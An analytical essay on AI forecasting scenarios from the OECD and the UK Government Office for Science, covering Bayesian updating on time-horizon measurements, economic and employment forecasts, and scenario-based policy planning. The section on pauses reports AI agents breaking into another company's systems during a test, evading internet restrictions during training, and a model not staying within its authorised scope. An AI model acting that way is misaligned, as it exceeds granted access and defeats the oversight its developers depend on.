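Some of these figures were soon out of date. In February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper, METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed the four hours given in the stalled scenario. By November, the reported horizon was about a working week, close to what the paper gives for 2030 if progress slows. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues allow for this, giving the example of rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau. Anyone using the scenarios today should keep the four rules but start from current measurements.

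The paper gives no probabilities because its authors think the evidence is too weak to rule out any scenario or to say how likely each one is. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, but all thought a wide range was plausible and had little confidence in their predictions. There is also the practical obstacle that the probabilities would not have to add up to 100%, because the scenarios don't cover every possibility and one can turn into another.

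### The British government's five scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science published its own set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. Its five scenarios have only three levels of capability between them. The report rates capability, adoption, effects on jobs and three other uncertainties from 1 to 5, where 1 and 5 are the plausible extremes for 2030.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Employment in 2030 |
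|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses mostly among junior staff in a few sectors |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Significant layoffs in the most exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Overall unemployment stable |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment at recession levels |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment above recession levels |

At the lowest level of capability, AI systems write nearly all code but are weak at original insights and open-ended tasks, and people still have to step in occasionally. At the middle level, they contribute several important scientific insights and complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or more, within limits that people set. At the highest level, they pursue goals over any length of time and make decades' worth of discoveries in years.

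The British set has no equivalent of the OECD's stall scenario. In its two slowest scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026. A department that used only this set would not test its plans against the possibility that AI stops improving next year.

The Government Office for Science also doesn't assign likelihoods to its scenarios. For the original version in 2023, its team took two extremes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 32 combinations, and discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five most varied and informative. Because they chose for variety, having one take-off scenario among the five doesn't imply a 20% chance of a take-off.

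The two sets describe very similar abilities, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was one of the outside experts who advised on the British one.

### An illustrative update

Probabilities let a forecaster work out how much a new result should change their mind. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that at the start of 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes, a forecaster defined the OECD's four scenarios so that exactly one would come true. The forecaster gave each scenario a probability, then estimated how likely it was, under each one, that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by the end of 2027.

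Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a scenario S after a result E:

P(S|E) = P(S)·P(E|S)/P(E)

P(E|S) is the chance of the result if the scenario is true. P(E), the overall chance of the result, is the sum of P(S)·P(E|S) over the four scenarios. Here that is 0.002 + 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.19, or about 49%.

| Scenario | Initial probability | Chance of eight hours by end of 2027 | New probability if it happens | New probability if it doesn't |
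|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 10% | 2% | 0% | 19% |
| Slows | 30% | 20% | 12% | 47% |
| Continues | 40% | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| Accelerates | 20% | 95% | 39% | 2% |

One result can therefore move the accelerated scenario from 20% to either 39% or 2%. The two possible updates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current estimate. For example, "continues" has a 49% chance of rising to 49% and a 51% chance of falling to 32%, which averages to the original 40%. If the average were higher, the forecaster would already expect to raise the estimate and should do so now.

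The chances in the third column need as much care as the initial probabilities. If the forecaster had given slow progress a 50% chance of producing the result instead of 20%, the result would have lowered the probability of slow progress only from 30% to 26%. These chances should follow from the scenario definitions, and they go out of date when new measurements appear.

This example went out of date in May 2026, with the 3.1-hour result for Claude Mythos Preview. If the next doubling took seven months and the one after that 30% longer, the horizon would reach eight hours around March 2027. Even slow progress would therefore probably reach eight hours in time, so reaching it would hardly help to tell the scenarios apart. A forecaster should update on the May measurement, then choose a new test for which the remaining scenarios predict different results.

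### Why known abilities leave the outcome open

The probability of a consequence depends on the scenarios and on what would follow from each:

P(outcome) = sum of P(S)·P(outcome|S)

Suppose two people accept the initial probabilities above but disagree about the chance of mass unemployment by 2030. One puts it at 1%, 2%, 10% and 40% in the four scenarios, which gives 13% overall. The other puts it at 1%, 5%, 30% and 80%, which gives 30%. Even if they agreed about every future benchmark result, they could still want very different policies.

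Forecasts of economic growth differ much more than that. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the estimate from four figures:

1. Language models could affect about 20% of the tasks in the US economy, measured by wages.
2. Automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of those tasks.
3. It would reduce labour costs on them by about 30%.
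4. Labour makes up about half of the total cost of these tasks, so the total cost would fall by about 15%.

When costs fall by 15%, the same money buys 1/0.85 times as much, a gain of 17.6%. The effect on the whole economy is therefore

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.176 ≈ 0.8%

which is close to Acemoglu's figure. Output can grow by more than productivity, because companies also invest more. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses 1.25% over ten years for its version of his forecast, or about 0.12% a year.

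Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for better versions of the language models of 2024, but he objects that it leaves out the new abilities AI will probably gain within those ten years. The second figure, from a study of computer vision, has a similar problem, because a task that is too expensive to automate this year may be cheap to automate in three years.

We can put this objection into the same formula. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automating 60% of those were worthwhile, the gain would be 6.3%, eight times as large. That is close to the 7% over ten years that *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes from a Goldman Sachs study. But even if AI took over every task, a 15% saving could raise productivity by only 17.6% in total. The same paper considers a scenario, based on forecasts by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which the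 economy grows by 30% every year. No choice of task shares in Acemoglu's formula can produce that growth. It would require much larger savings, or AI that does what the formula leaves out, such as inventing new products and speeding up research.

Slow adoption is a better defence of Acemoglu's estimate than the claim that AI won't improve. His ten-year forecast ends in 2034, so an ability that first appears in 2030 would have only four years to spread through the economy. Erdil's objection is convincing about what AI will be able to do, but it doesn't show that companies will use it in time. Acemoglu's 0.8% is probably too low, though over such a short period the error could be much smaller than the growth in AI's abilities suggests.

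### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy research, and 38 superforecasters for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the most detailed survey on this question. They also questioned 401 members of the public, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who dates the survey to between October 2025 and February 2026. Everyone therefore answered before the AI advances and accidents of summer 2026.

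Futurism reports the economists' average probabilities for AI in 2030. They gave 47% to moderate progress, with systems that can run partly autonomous research laboratories, write high-quality novels and complete complex projects under supervision. They gave 14% to rapid progress, with systems that do years of research in days, produce prize-winning books and music, and act as independently as a chief executive. Economists have a reputation for doubting predictions about AI, but this group gave at least moderate progress a 61% chance, leaving 39% for anything slower.

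Their employment forecasts were much less dramatic. The median economist expected the American labour force participation rate, then about 61.9%, to fall by 1.6% in five years. (Futurism doesn't specify per cent or percentage points, so the new rate could be 60.9% or 60.3%.) If AI progressed rapidly, the economists expected the rate to be 59.3% by 2030, which would be its first time below 60% in over five decades. All three expert groups thought that faster AI progress would mean lower employment.

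Even in the rapid scenario, where software can do a chief executive's job, the economists forecast that the labor force participation rate would fall by only 2.6 percentage points. They may have expected employers to adopt such systems slowly. The forecast fall may also be small because the rate counts people who are looking for work as well as those who have it, so someone who loses a job to AI and keeps applying for others doesn't lower it. A forecaster interested in job losses would also need forecasts of unemployment and wages.

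Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed mostly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it will arrive. Better capability forecasts would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place. To reduce it, researchers need evidence about what employers do when a new ability becomes available, for example from companies that have had the same AI system for different lengths of time.

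Experts strongly favoured targeted policies such as retraining. The public supported those but also wanted a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

### Adoption

Many people can start using AI long before employers let it work alone. The Government Office for Science notes that ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025. But asking a chatbot to improve an email changes very little about how an employer works. The larger economic effects come when a company lets an agent handle a whole process and reorganises its staff around it.

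That takes longer, for reasons that more capable models don't necessarily remove. In Slow Burn, companies use AI widely but give it little access or independence because they don't know who would be legally liable for its mistakes, the systems are not reliable enough, and some people object to AI in schools, hospitals and courts. Better models would help with reliability, but a hospital with no legal basis for letting software prescribe drugs would still need the law to change.

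Employers also decide whether AI replaces their staff or helps them produce more. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI systems can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, most companies use them to increase output and keep people involved, partly because of the law and a shortage of computing power. Unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most companies automate the jobs, and only half of the people they replace find new ones. The experts interviewed for the OECD paper said that how much human involvement an AI system needs is partly a design choice.

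The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, but it warns that high capability and low adoption could also occur together. None of its five scenarios explores that combination, even though it is the one in which capability forecasts would mislead planners most.

### Pauses and withheld models

Developers can also decide to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

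In a further incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

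Short pauses have little effect on a long-term trend. If time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks makes every later horizon about 8% shorter. Stopping for six months makes it 65% shorter, but each threshold arrives only six months late. The real delay would usually be smaller, because researchers can work on new methods during a pause, and when one company stops, its rivals may continue.

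When developers are known to be withholding models, a year without a published advance is also much weaker evidence of slow progress. In the worked example, the probability of the accelerated scenario fell to 2% if nobody reported an eight-hour horizon by the end of 2027. Suppose companies might keep such a model to themselves, so that the chance of a published result in that scenario is 65% instead of 95%. The scenario's probability then falls only to 12%.

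These pauses were voluntary, and a forecaster can't assume that they will continue or that governments will require them. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to control its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The same month, President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Neither the OECD nor the British scenarios examine a deliberate slowdown in detail. Hobbs and colleagues mention policy as one possible cause of a stall, and the Government Office for Science leaves UK government action out of its scenarios so that officials can test their own policies against them.

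### Are political forecasts worse than technical ones?

Decisions like these may be harder to predict than the technology. In the December forum post *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputation on technical questions, where they could extend a trend line and take the result seriously even when it sounded like science fiction. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an advantage over the market.) The future of AI increasingly depends on politics, international relations, the economy and culture, where the same people have a worse record.

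The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the following five years that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before he led the AI Futures Project. Nardo draws on two gradings of it, one by Kokotajlo in an interview with *Asterisk* and one by an independent reader.

According to Nardo, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then act as agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. His mistakes were mostly about society. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, which he now says was smaller than he feared. He thought the internet would split into separate ideological networks, which didn't happen, and he says he was "probably just wrong" that AI would change people's political views.

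This supports Nardo's argument, but the division is less clear than it seems. One successful prediction, that by 2023 AI companies would earn enough to cover training runs costing over $100 million, was an economic forecast. Another, that companies would control what chatbots say about their feelings, was a forecast about corporate behaviour. Nardo's list is also a selection and doesn't weight predictions by difficulty. "2026 is the age of the AI assistant" is much easier to get right than a figure for training compute.

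His group's later scenario, AI 2027, gives some further support. It predicted that China would bring its AI laboratories and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo calls its technical forecasts roughly on track, which is a little generous, since the AI Futures Project's own grading put overall progress at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. A forecast that runs some months late is still useful, but planning for a centralised Chinese programme that doesn't exist could be a serious mistake.

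Both works come from the same small group, and people still discuss the 2021 post largely because so much of it came true, so this is not enough evidence to show that technical forecasts are better in general. It does show that someone who is very good at predicting AI's abilities can be much worse at predicting society's response, which fits Tetlock's finding that political specialists barely beat chance.

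Nardo adds that forecasts have become less precise. The 2021 post described one future in detail, whereas the AI 2027 group now gives wide ranges of dates, which also depend on whether companies agree to slow down. Nardo attributes this to the growing importance of politics. The forecasters may also have become more careful. Either way, it makes sense to give separate forecasts for a world with a coordinated slowdown and one without. We can't predict from a trend line whether the United States and China will reach an agreement, but it can help us estimate what AI will be able to do if they don't.

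### Planning for several scenarios

The Government Office for Science suggests testing each proposed policy against every scenario to see where it fails, and prioritising actions that help in more than one scenario. Officials can also choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. And they can ask what would happen if one of their assumptions turned out to be false, such as the assumption that safety tests will catch a dangerous model.

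Britain's health department tried this with the three most advanced scenarios. It assumed that AI would become highly capable, because it thought the more important question was how the health system would use and govern such AI. It then asked doctors, regulators and outside experts whether the results were credible. The exercise is a demanding test of whether the department is ready for powerful AI, but it can't be used to estimate how much money the department would waste if that AI came late.

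Probabilities help with that question. In another invented example, an agency can build a defence programme for £60 million. Without it, the damage will be £100 million if AI progress continues or accelerates. The initial probabilities from the worked update give those two scenarios a combined 60% chance, so doing nothing has an expected cost of £60 million, the same as the price of the programme.

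A third option is to spend £5 million on preparation now and build the programme only if a model reaches the eight-hour horizon by the end of 2027.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | £60 million |
| Build the programme now | £60 million |
| Prepare, then build only if the result arrives | £52 million |

The last figure is the £5 million, plus a 49% chance of spending £60 million, plus a 17% chance of suffering the damage because the warning never came. Waiting is the cheapest plan here as long as preparation costs less than about £13 million, but it also has to leave enough time to prepare. If the programme takes three years to build, an agency that starts at the end of 2027 will not finish until the end of 2030, so it should begin the slowest parts, such as hiring and legislation, straight away.

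An agency that doesn't trust its probabilities can work out how wrong they would have to be to change the decision. If the choice is only between building now and doing nothing, building is cheaper whenever the two faster scenarios together have more than a 60% chance, so someone who puts that chance at 70% should make the same choice as someone who puts it at 95%, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

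The warning signs should match the harm the agency is worried about. A cybersecurity agency can rely mostly on capability tests, but a labour ministry also needs to track how many employers let AI agents complete work without review, and how many have stopped hiring for the jobs those agents do. Each should publish in advance the levels that would trigger action, so that others can check whether it acts.
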